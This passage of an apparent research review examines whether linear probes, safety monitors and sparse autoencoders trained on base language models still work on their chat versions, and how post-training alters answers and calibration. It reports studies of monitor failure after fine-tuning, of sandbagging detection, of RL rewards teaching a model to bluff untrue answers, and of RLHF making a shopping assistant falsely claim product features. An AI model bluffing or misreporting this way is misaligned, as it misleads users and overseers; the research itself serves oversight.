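The rotation in the table is the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's. Each direction runs from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean on unsafe prompts. Simple geometry suggests that a 30° rotation causes only a modest loss for a fixed probe.

Take two dimensions and let each class form a round cloud with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. In the base model, the safe cloud is centred on (0, 0) and the unsafe cloud on (2, 0). A probe with w = (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate, so it sees the full distance of 2 between the classes. This distance, measured in units of the spread, is the class separation d′. If the scores follow normal distributions,

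AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d′ = 2, the AUC is Φ(1.41), or 0.92.

If the safety direction rotates by 30° and keeps its length, the centre of the unsafe cloud moves to (1.73, 1). The old probe still uses only the first coordinate, so the distance it measures falls from 2 to 1.73, which is cos 30°, or 0.87, of the original. Its AUC falls to Φ(1.22), or 0.89. A new probe along the rotated direction would recover the full distance of 2. So even in the worst case this picture allows, a 30° rotation lowers the AUC by only about 0.03. The old probe would keep 0.96 of the original distance after a 17° rotation and 0.82 after a 35° rotation.

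Tsatsos converted the measured AUCs back into separations and divided the transferred probe's separation by the fresh probe's. On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 predicted from the angles. This is probably because real activations are not spread equally in all directions. A probe responds only to movement along w, and part of the rotation can lie in directions that do not affect its output and would not help a fresh probe much either.

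Suppose instead that prompts in both classes in the example vary three times as much along the second coordinate as along the first. The new gap of 1 along the second coordinate then amounts to only a third of a unit of separation. The best fresh probe reaches a separation of √(1.73² + 0.33²), or 1.76, and the old probe still reaches 1.73. The old probe therefore achieves 0.98 of the available separation, although the angle between the safety directions is still 30°.

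This explanation is tentative because the distilled models provide only four values, each with a wide margin of error. On the chat models, the share ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, above the prediction in two families and below it in the other two. More generally, the angle was a poor guide to the change in AUC. For example, Qwen2.5-14B's chat model had one of the smallest rotations but the largest change in AUC on XSTest, an increase.

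Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by comparable amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these in the same way, from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. An auditor therefore learns little from finding that a direction has moved unless they also test the probe itself.

### Harmful meaning or alarming words?

A probe can separate harmful from harmless requests by relying on vocabulary rather than harmfulness, for example when one class is full of words such as "bomb" and the other consists of recipes. The standard check is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on word or character counts from the same prompts, without activations. If the baseline scores as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents harmfulness. A probe that clearly outperforms the baseline is using information in the activations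 that the counts miss.

The check also affects how to interpret successful transfer. Any post-trained model still has to represent the words in its prompt, so a probe that mostly detects words should keep working after post-training whether or not the model's representation of harm is preserved.

On XSTest, Tsatsos's best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728, and the base probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, the classifier reached 0.640, and the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The lead was smallest for Llama-3.1-8B, where the error ranges of the probe and the classifier overlapped.

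The probes made many mistakes when used as filters on their own base models. At the default threshold, an estimated "unsafe" probability of one half, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. The AUC hardly changed, even though the flag rates did, because it depends only on the order of the scores and not on where they fall relative to a threshold. A probe reused on another model therefore needs a new threshold. The same problem occurs with a new dataset. Thresholds that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

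*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case that such probes read surface patterns. Its probes for malicious requests were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% too. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests correctly and flagged the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%, which shows that the probes had learned to react to phrasing typical of malicious requests. They also reacted to individual trigger words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

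*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even steeper fall, from an AUC of 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. A score that far below 0.5 means the probe ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

These results are compatible with the good scores on XSTest. Tsatsos trained probes on prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes, so a probe could not succeed by spotting those words. Wang and colleagues used ordinary collections of malicious and benign prompts, which allow that shortcut. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time on every collection tested. The probes' failures therefore seem to come more from their training data than from the models' representations.

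Wang and colleagues also compared fresh probes on three base models and their chat versions. On familiar data, all six scored above 99%. On malicious requests from a new source, accuracy collapsed in both versions:

| Accuracy on unfamiliar malicious requests | Base | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.7% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues describe the chat models as slightly better on unfamiliar data, but their figures show this only for Gemma. The weakness on unfamiliar data existed before post-training and remained after it.

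Probes sometimes outperform text-only baselines by a wide margin. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model had written any code, whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The probe reached an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. But length is a weaker baseline than word counts, so this comparison doesn't show how well the wording of the task could predict the result.

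### Information that chat models decline to state

Refusals are another way to test whether information survives post-training. A chat model may refuse a question that its base model answers, and the refusal alone doesn't show whether the chat model still encodes an answer.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions with numerical answers, such as the average rate of substance abuse in an occupation. The questions covered countries, occupations, political figures and invented names. They tested the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-2B and Yi-6B. Their probes read activations from a neutral sentence that only introduced the country, person or occupation, and predicted the number the model would give. New probes trained on the chat version of Gemma-2-9B often predicted its numbers for occupations with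 a correlation of about 0.7, and in some cases above 0.9. Results were weaker for the two smaller models.

Probes trained on the base models often predicted the chat models' numbers about as well as new probes trained on the chat models. Transfer was much less reliable for political figures and invented names, although the new probes also did badly in many of those cases. Shrivastava and Holtzman report the score of the best layer, which inflates the results for both kinds of probe.

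The values the probes recover are closer to stereotypes the model has absorbed than to facts about the world, and many of the questions have no sound answer. These stereotypes do seem to affect other outputs. For some attributes, including the share of women in an occupation, the probe's values correlated above 0.7 with the ranking from the chat model's pairwise comparisons of occupations. For these attributes, post-training appears to have suppressed the direct answer but left the underlying association readable. An auditor who saw only refusals could easily miss that association, which a probe could find.

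### When old probes fail

Tsatsos may have tested an unusually easy case. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on two finished chat models. Duan then either compressed each model by storing its weights less precisely or fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Compression barely harmed the probes. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC, and 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan treated as unusable.

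How often probes got worse depended heavily on what they detected. Across all the updates, 57% of the tests of privacy probes, which detect personal information, showed a drop of at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests from another dataset, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for probes trained on XSTest. The most encouraging evidence on transfer from base to chat models also comes from XSTest, the most stable of the four prompt sets in Duan's tests, so a probe for personal information trained on a base model might do much worse on a chat model.

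Most of the probes failed because their old direction no longer fit the updated model. When Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cases, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models, fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applying the original probe to the mapped activations. This fixed all 111 probes that needed repair in a targeted test. Privacy probes that had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC returned to roughly their original 0.855. An auditor needs access to the old model to use this method, and Duan did not test it between a base model and its chat version.

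A probe for correct answers can also fail when moved to another model, even if a probe trained on that model still works. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved probes between six chat models. They described each prompt by the angles between its internal representation and those of a shared set of example prompts. On two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the transferred probes identified the correct answer with an average AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.962 for probes trained on the model being tested. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probes reached only 0.725, compared with 0.891.

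For deception, the available evidence covers transfer between tasks, not between a base model and its chat version. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets when tested on the same kind of data they were trained on. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), a probe trained on other data scored only 0.606 at detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, while probes trained on the target tasks reached at least 0.869 on all three tasks. The gap resembles the one on TruthfulQA, but here it came from a change of task. A deception probe might therefore fail on a chat model because the examples differ, so a study would need to use the same examples on both models to attribute the failure to post-training.

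Truth offers the clearest comparison of transferred and fresh probes. Du and colleagues' transferred and fresh truth probes scored within a few percentage points of each other on chat models. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained fresh truth probes on checkpoints of Olmo 3, varying the number of labelled examples. Probe error was lower on the post-trained versions than on the base model at every number of labels, for both the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. Error had already fallen during pretraining. With a million labels, it dropped from 0.286 early in the smaller model's pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model.

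## Do a chat model's answers reflect what it represents?

A chat model's answers often fail to use information that a probe can read in its activations. Base models' answers do too, and post-training can make this better or worse, depending on the question. In the most detailed comparison, chat models were worse than their base models at telling whether a human or an AI had written a text, but several were much better at judging statements that contain "not". The difference in confidence is more consistent. Chat models give wrong answers with near-certainty far more often than base models do, although a probe can still partly separate right answers from wrong.

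### A common scale for answers and probes

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock scores answers and probes on the same scale, from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse human judgment. The theory separates sensitivity, how well a judge tells two classes apart, from the criterion, how readily the judge gives one answer rather than the other.

Laubrock asked six base models and their chat versions, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The score for each text was

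ln P("AI") − ln P("human")

averaged over two prompts that named the options in opposite orders. Sensitivity is the same class separation, d′, that Tsatsos calculated for probes, and it follows from the AUC in the same way:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z is the inverse of Φ, and an AUC above 0.5 means that AI texts tend to score higher than human texts. An AUC of 0.80 gives z = 0.84 and d′ = 1.19. Pure guessing gives d′ = 0, and an AUC of 0.40 gives d′ = −0.36.

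A bias toward one answer cannot make d′ negative. Suppose two AI texts score 2 and 1, and two human texts score 0 and −1. If a bias toward "human" lowers every score by 5, the model will answer "human" each time and be wrong about both AI texts. But both AI texts still score above both human texts, so the AUC is still 1. d′ is negative only when human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do, which means something in the texts is moving the answer the wrong way.

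### Authorship judgments

Laubrock used three collections of German texts: chat messages by students, segments of local newspaper articles, and summaries of textbook chapters. Each collection also included AI-generated texts on the same topics. The students had never published their messages, so no model could have memorised them.

Probes at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network, separated the classes well. Their median d′ was 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, so the probes may have detected little more than ordinary differences in wording. That hardly affects this comparison, which tests whether the answers reflected information that was available in both the text and the activations.

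The chat models' answers mostly did not reflect what the models represented. The table gives the d′ of the answers, with the base model before the arrow and the chat model after. Both models received the same plain prompt, so the chat template cannot explain the differences.

| Model | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
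| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons, with a mean change of −0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Laubrock also tried rewording the prompt and moving the question before the text. The mean over all three prompts was still −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every prompt, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

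These figures describe graded preferences. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts, so someone who saw only the answers would have noticed a consistent bias toward one answer but missed the reversed order in the preferences. Larger models may do better, but commercial models still had the problem in a pilot. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the AI chat messages, labelled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively.

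Part of the problem is that the models associate the wrong features with AI writing. On the chat messages, most chat models' answers leaned toward "AI" when the text had long words, many adjectives or nouns, or was hard to read. The AI messages in this collection instead differed from the students' messages in having more verbs and a more varied vocabulary. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose, but did not test this.

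Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt raised d′ in most conditions. But the examples helped both base and chat models, and the chat model still scored lower than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock compared. A wrong idea of what AI text looks like can therefore explain some of the poor performance, but not why post-training made it worse.

Checkpoints from individual stages suggest that the decline mostly occurred during SFT and that preference training added little to it in most cases. On the textbook summaries, Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed near zero through reinforcement learning and DPO. OLMo 2 fell from −0.12 to −0.50 and finished at −0.44. One exception was the Instruct version of OLMo 3, which declined on the chat messages only when DPO began.

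### Finding where the change occurs

Laubrock used two techniques to locate the change, both of which combine a base model with its SFT checkpoint. Model stitching takes the first layers from one model and the remaining layers from the other, and passes the residual stream between them unchanged. The two parts work together because the SFT checkpoint was trained from the base model's weights.

On the textbook summaries, how well a stitched model judged depended more on its lower layers than on its upper ones. If SFT had changed only the final step that produces the answer, the stitched model would have judged as well as the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers. With the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT checkpoint, Apertus reached a d′ of 0.59, slightly better than the base model's 0.43. With the sources swapped, its d′ was −0.50. In OLMo 2, six early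 SFT layers were enough to produce the full loss.

The −0.50 is far below the SFT checkpoint's own −0.04, which is also a warning that stitched models can have faults that neither parent has. Laubrock checked for such faults with factual statements, which both checkpoints judged about equally well, and the stitched models stayed within or close to their parents' range. But those judgments were far from chance, so a small disturbance would do them less harm. On the chat messages, the first eight SFT layers also did not reproduce the effect of SFT. Stitching identifies weights that can carry the difference, but it does not show where the difference arises during normal use.

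Activation patching makes a narrower change. Like causal tracing, it copies activations at one layer for chosen tokens, but it copies them from one checkpoint to the other, with both given the same prompt.

At layer 16, swapping activations between the base model and the SFT checkpoint at the tokens of the text had almost no effect. The Apertus base model still scored 0.43 with the SFT checkpoint's activations there. Swapping activations at the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, transferred the whole difference in score. The Apertus base model dropped to −0.42, and the SFT checkpoint rose from −0.04 to 0.41. In OLMo 2, the same swap raised the SFT checkpoint from −0.50 to 0.04.

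By the middle of the network, the two checkpoints' activations at the text were interchangeable for this judgment. The checkpoints differed in the information from the text that had reached the later tokens. At some layers below 14 in Apertus, the activations at the text accounted for roughly a quarter to a half of the difference, but in OLMo 2 they accounted for none of it at any layer.

Probes gave similar results at the tokens of the text. Those transferred between base and chat models lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. Many of these probes were already at the maximum score, so only the chat messages were a demanding test, and the largest loss there was 0.16. The result at the last token, where the answer forms, is less reassuring for an auditor, because transferred probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network.

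In four of the six families, new probes at the last token also did worse on the chat model than on the base model for at least one collection of texts. For Gemma 3 4B, d′ fell by 0.52 on the newspaper segments and 0.90 on the textbook summaries. For Qwen3, it fell by 0.38 on the textbook summaries. Probes showed no decline for OLMo 2, and for Apertus they did worse on one collection and better on another. These declines are a real loss of legibility, whereas new probes for truth and harmful requests tended to do slightly better on chat models. The loss is confined to the last token, though, and an auditor can largely avoid it by probing the text tokens instead.

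### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Laubrock asked the models whether each of 748 matched pairs of negated statements was true or false. Probes separated true from false perfectly in every base model and nearly perfectly in every chat model. The highest d′ that this number of pairs allows is 4.54, and the answers reached these values:

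| d′ of the answers | Base | After SFT | Final chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

Four base models gave poor answers even though their activations represented the truth, and post-training fixed the answers of all four. The two Gemma results are less certain, because one Gemma base model put only 18% of its probability on the words "True" and "False", and the other only 25%.

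The base models' answers may have followed a simpler property than truth. Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, such as one that places a city in a country, and applied it to their negated versions. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, the probe tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43 respectively. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belong together and to miss the "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe had a d′ of 0.69 and 3.05. An auditor who trains a truth probe only on plain statements could therefore get systematically wrong readings from some base models, and fewer wrong readings from their tuned versions.

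In OLMo 2, the repair came largely from SFT changing how the model encodes a negated statement, rather than only how it reads that encoding out. Replacing the base model's layer 12 activations at the statement's tokens with the SFT checkpoint's produced 82% of the improvement. Everything else still came from the base model, so its upper layers could already use the new encoding. In Apertus, the same swap transferred at most 23% of the improvement, and most of the repair appeared at the tokens after the statement.

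Post-training had little effect on answers about diverse facts. OLMo 2's base answers already scored 1.79 on these statements, close to the probe's 2.15, so there was little unused information for post-training to bring out. On a fourth judgment, whether a hotel review is genuine, probes scored between 2.5 and 3.0, but answers never scored above 0.86. Post-training raised the answers' scores in some models and lowered them in others. The base models all tended to treat positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones, and post-training removed this bias.

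### Training data can set the direction

The training data may explain why post-training helps with negation and hurts with authorship. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge a statement true or false, but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. A keyword search can miss unusual phrasings, and a correlation across two tasks is weak evidence, so Laubrock also ran an experiment.

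Each run started from the OLMo 2 base model and used the same 20,000 conversations from its original SFT data. Some runs added 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts with correct labels, and others added them with random labels. The d′ of the resulting answers, averaged over three runs, was:

| Test texts | Conversations only | Correct labels | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New news texts | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
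| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Adding about 2,000 correct examples was enough to make the model's answers reflect information it already represented. The examples improved answers even on textbook summaries, a genre they didn't include. On the chat messages, however, the same correct labels pushed accuracy below chance.

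The difference between chat messages and news explains this. A probe trained on the original base model to recognise AI-written news tended to score human-written chat messages slightly higher than AI-written ones (d′ = −0.44). After the model was trained with correct labels, its answers to individual messages correlated at 0.68 with that probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training with random labels. Training with correct labels had evidently tied the model's answers to the features that mark AI-written news, and the answers followed those features even on chat messages, where they were misleading.

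Throughout, probes at the text tokens transferred between the base model and the tuned versions with almost no loss. The experiment shows that a small amount of training data can redirect the answers while leaving the representation of the text nearly intact, but not that this happened in OLMo 2's official post-training. The conversation-only runs did not reproduce the official checkpoint's drop to about −0.5 on newspaper segments and textbook summaries, perhaps because they used 2% of the data and trained only a small set of added weights.

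### Rewards for untrue answers

Reinforcement learning can create a similar gap when its reward favours an untrue answer. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) set up a logic task in which a model must say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. The model received a reward of b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It received a reward of r for answering "underivable", but only if it also listed everything that does follow from the facts and rules and a program accepted the list.

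When the goal does not follow, answering "derivable" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r if the model produces a correct list, which it does with probability p, so honesty earns more on average only if p·r is greater than b. The starting model for the easier puzzles had p = 0.77, so r had to be at least 1.3 times b. No run above this threshold ended in a collapse of honesty. Below it, the model came to bluff on at least 80% of the puzzles whose goal did not follow, unless training raised p in time.

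Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small chat model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and deliberately chose rewards that could favour bluffing. After the model's honesty collapsed, a linear probe fitted before this training could still recover the right answer on the easier puzzles. This shows that RLVR can lead a model to give wrong answers while the right ones remain readable inside it, but the experiment did not test how often ordinary training has this effect.

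Preference training can also make a model's claims less faithful to the information in its prompt. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The prompt either stated that a cheap product had a feature the customer wanted, stated that it lacked the feature, or gave no information about it. Claims that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the prompt had no information about it, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the prompt stated that it was missing.

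Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. Their evidence is the probability the model assigned to answers on multiple-choice questions about the same feature. Those probabilities are also outputs, so they show that two ways of questioning the model give different results, but not what its activations contain. The reward they used also targeted satisfaction more directly than a general-purpose training recipe would.

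### Confidence after post-training

A model can rank answers correctly and still report too much confidence in them. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it assigns 80% probability. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |accuracy − average confidence|

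If half of a model's predictions have 95% confidence and 75% accuracy, and the other half have 55% confidence and 55% accuracy, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early source for a loss of calibration after post-training, and researchers still cite it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) links the problem partly to benchmarks that reward guessing, since most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

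Newer models show the same loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The base models had ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10, while the chat models, used with their templates, had ECEs between 0.11 and 0.42, although they answered more questions correctly. On average, tuning alone added 0.131 to the ECE and the template added another 0.027, so most of the increase came from the change in the weights.

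Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried three ways of asking models to state their confidence, and with each one, every chat model was still worse calibrated than its base model. When the prompt presented an answer as the chat model's own rather than the user's, average confidence in it rose by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. Since the answer was identical, part of the overconfidence must depend on who appears to have given it.

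Laubrock found a related exaggeration in how chat models respond to a stated base rate. Some prompts said that 20% of the texts were AI-written, and others said 80%. An ideal judge would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, from the 20% prompts to the 80% prompts. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40, while five of the six chat models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93. But chat models gave more extreme scores to everything, so they may not have given the stated share more weight relative to the text.

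### Confident errors, stage by stage

Average calibration doesn't show how often a model is almost certain and wrong, which is the costliest case for a user who relies on confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted such errors on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and called a wrong answer confident if this was at least 0.95. These are their results for the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The last column follows from the other two:

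| Checkpoint | Confident errors | Confident correct answers | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 63 (0.3%) | 6.5% | 4% |
| SFT | 258 (1.2%) | 13.3% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 (2.8%) | 21.3% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 (3.8%) | 24.6% | 13% |

The number of confident errors grew more than thirteenfold. Much of that growth came from the model becoming more confident overall, including in its correct answers. For a user who trusts only answers above the threshold, the risk of a wrong answer roughly tripled, from 4% to 13%. Every training stage contributed to the increase, whereas in most of the authorship results the damage was complete after SFT.

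A second series of checkpoints, from Mistral-7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in full sentences of about 11 tokens, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" lowered its average probability. At a lower threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

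The exact multiples may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues give three different counts of confident errors for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from 23 to 63. Their chat models are less accurate than the base models in the main comparison but more accurate in the breakdown by dataset. The finding that chat models make more confident errors than base models is better supported. It holds for all five model families in the main comparison and agrees with the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues on different questions. Removing the chat template reduced the excess but did not eliminate it. In Mistral-7B, for example, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864, compared with 63 for the base model.

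Changes in entropy neurons did not explain this overconfidence, but the DPO loss offers a partial explanation. It always rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so further training keeps sharpening the probabilities even when the model has no relevant fact to draw on. In a test on Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the preference data to 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. A modified loss that stops rewarding the gap beyond a limit held confident errors to 1,559 after eight passes. Qwen3-8B showed no such runaway growth under ordinary DPO, so the effect varies between models.

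SFT does not always harm calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3 models that had already finished reinforcement learning regained well-calibrated confidence after SFT on their own correct solutions. Further reinforcement learning lowered the ECE only from 0.163 to 0.135, mainly because accuracy rose while the models stayed overconfident. The content and source of the training examples may matter more than whether the stage is called SFT or reinforcement learning.

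### Do the activations still track correctness?

Huang and colleagues trained probes to separate 2,000 confident correct answers from 2,000 confident errors, using the activations of Mistral-7B before and after ten passes of DPO:

| Probe AUC | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 0.739 | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 0.735 | 0.774 | 0.786 | 0.804 |

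The differences are within or close to the margins of error, so even heavy preference training left this signal about as readable as before. The starting model is labelled "base", but the DPO runs appear to start from a tuned checkpoint; the pretrained Mistral-7B made only 97 confident errors in the main comparison. The result is therefore better evidence about DPO than about the whole step from base model to chat model, and it covers only one model family.

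Signals taken from the output were weaker than the probes. Among confident answers from the chat version of Mistral-7B, average token probability separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.661, and the entropy of the final prediction with an AUC of 0.686. Agreement among ten sampled answers reached only 0.535, because the model usually repeated the same false answer. The probes and the output signals used different sets of answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

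Huang and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the activations at intermediate layers, to see which token each layer favoured. Whether a confident answer was right or wrong, the top two tokens stayed nearly level until the last 15% of the layers, and then one pulled far ahead. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations give no early warning of an error. But their own probes reached an AUC of 0.74 at layer 8, well above chance, which suggests only that the logit lens gives no early warning. The logit lens detects only support for particular next tokens, while a probe can use any linear pattern in the activations.

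A model's internal state may show that an answer is wrong without containing the right one. When the chat version of Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 6 among its candidates for the next token if the subject was well known, and 42 if it was obscure. A probe could help an auditor flag doubtful answers about both kinds of subject, but for obscure facts the model may have no correct answer to recover.

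## Are features in chat models as interpretable as features in base models?

No published study appears to have tested whether features are easier to name in a base model or in its chat version. Researchers have mostly tested whether a feature dictionary trained on the base model can still reconstruct the chat model's activations. It usually can, although transfer failed for one early model and in the deepest tested layer of another. But the same features can fire on different text after post-training, so a description written for the base model may no longer fit. Some features seem specific to chat models, and these are easy to interpret once researchers correct a flaw in the method that finds them.

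### Reusing the base model's dictionary

Kissane and colleagues ran the first test of dictionary transfer in 2024. They trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They then replaced the chat model's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Their measure was the share of loss recovered:

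(L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's ordinary prediction loss, Lₛ is the loss with reconstructed activations, and L₀ is the loss when the layer's activations are all set to zero. For the chat version of Mistral, L was 1.70 and L₀ was 10.37. The base model's SAE recovered 98.85% of the loss and the chat model's SAE recovered 99.01%, so Lₛ was about 1.80 and 1.79, respectively.

Both percentages make the SAEs look better than they are. A model with a whole layer set to zero is almost useless, so even a crude reconstruction recovers most of the loss. The small gap between the two SAEs is more informative, because it means the chat model predicts almost as well with the base model's SAE as with its own. However, the base SAE needed more active features per token.

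These figures exclude exceptionally large activations, fewer than 1% of the total, which neither SAE could reconstruct in the other model. Most of them occur at the token that marks the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues fixed this by training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, compared with the 800 million used to train a new SAE. They did not check whether the updated SAE's features were as easy to interpret as the new SAE's.

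Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.67 between the activations of Gemma 2B and those of a version fine-tuned to write Python, compared with 0.96 for Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The base SAE again did much worse on Gemma. The Gemma model had also been instruction-tuned before its Python training, so the two cases aren't equivalent, but transfer does seem to depend on how much training changed the activations.

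Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on the base models with ordinary pretraining text, then measured the share of activation variance the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Feeding the base model real chat conversations instead of pretraining text raised this share by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Most of the total increase of 7% to 8% therefore came from the change of text rather than from post-training.

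SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. They were also trained on chat conversations, the kind of text used in the test, so their advantage may come mostly from the training text rather than the model. The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing in either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which fits other evidence that Qwen's base models are already partly chat models.

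Their deepest SAEs were about three quarters of the way through each network, and transfer may get worse beyond that point. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six depths of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right. Up to layer 23, SAEs trained on the base model and on the instruction-tuned model had nearly the same effect on the tuned model's loss. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base model's SAE raised the loss much more than the tuned model's SAE did, including when the model was answering instructions.

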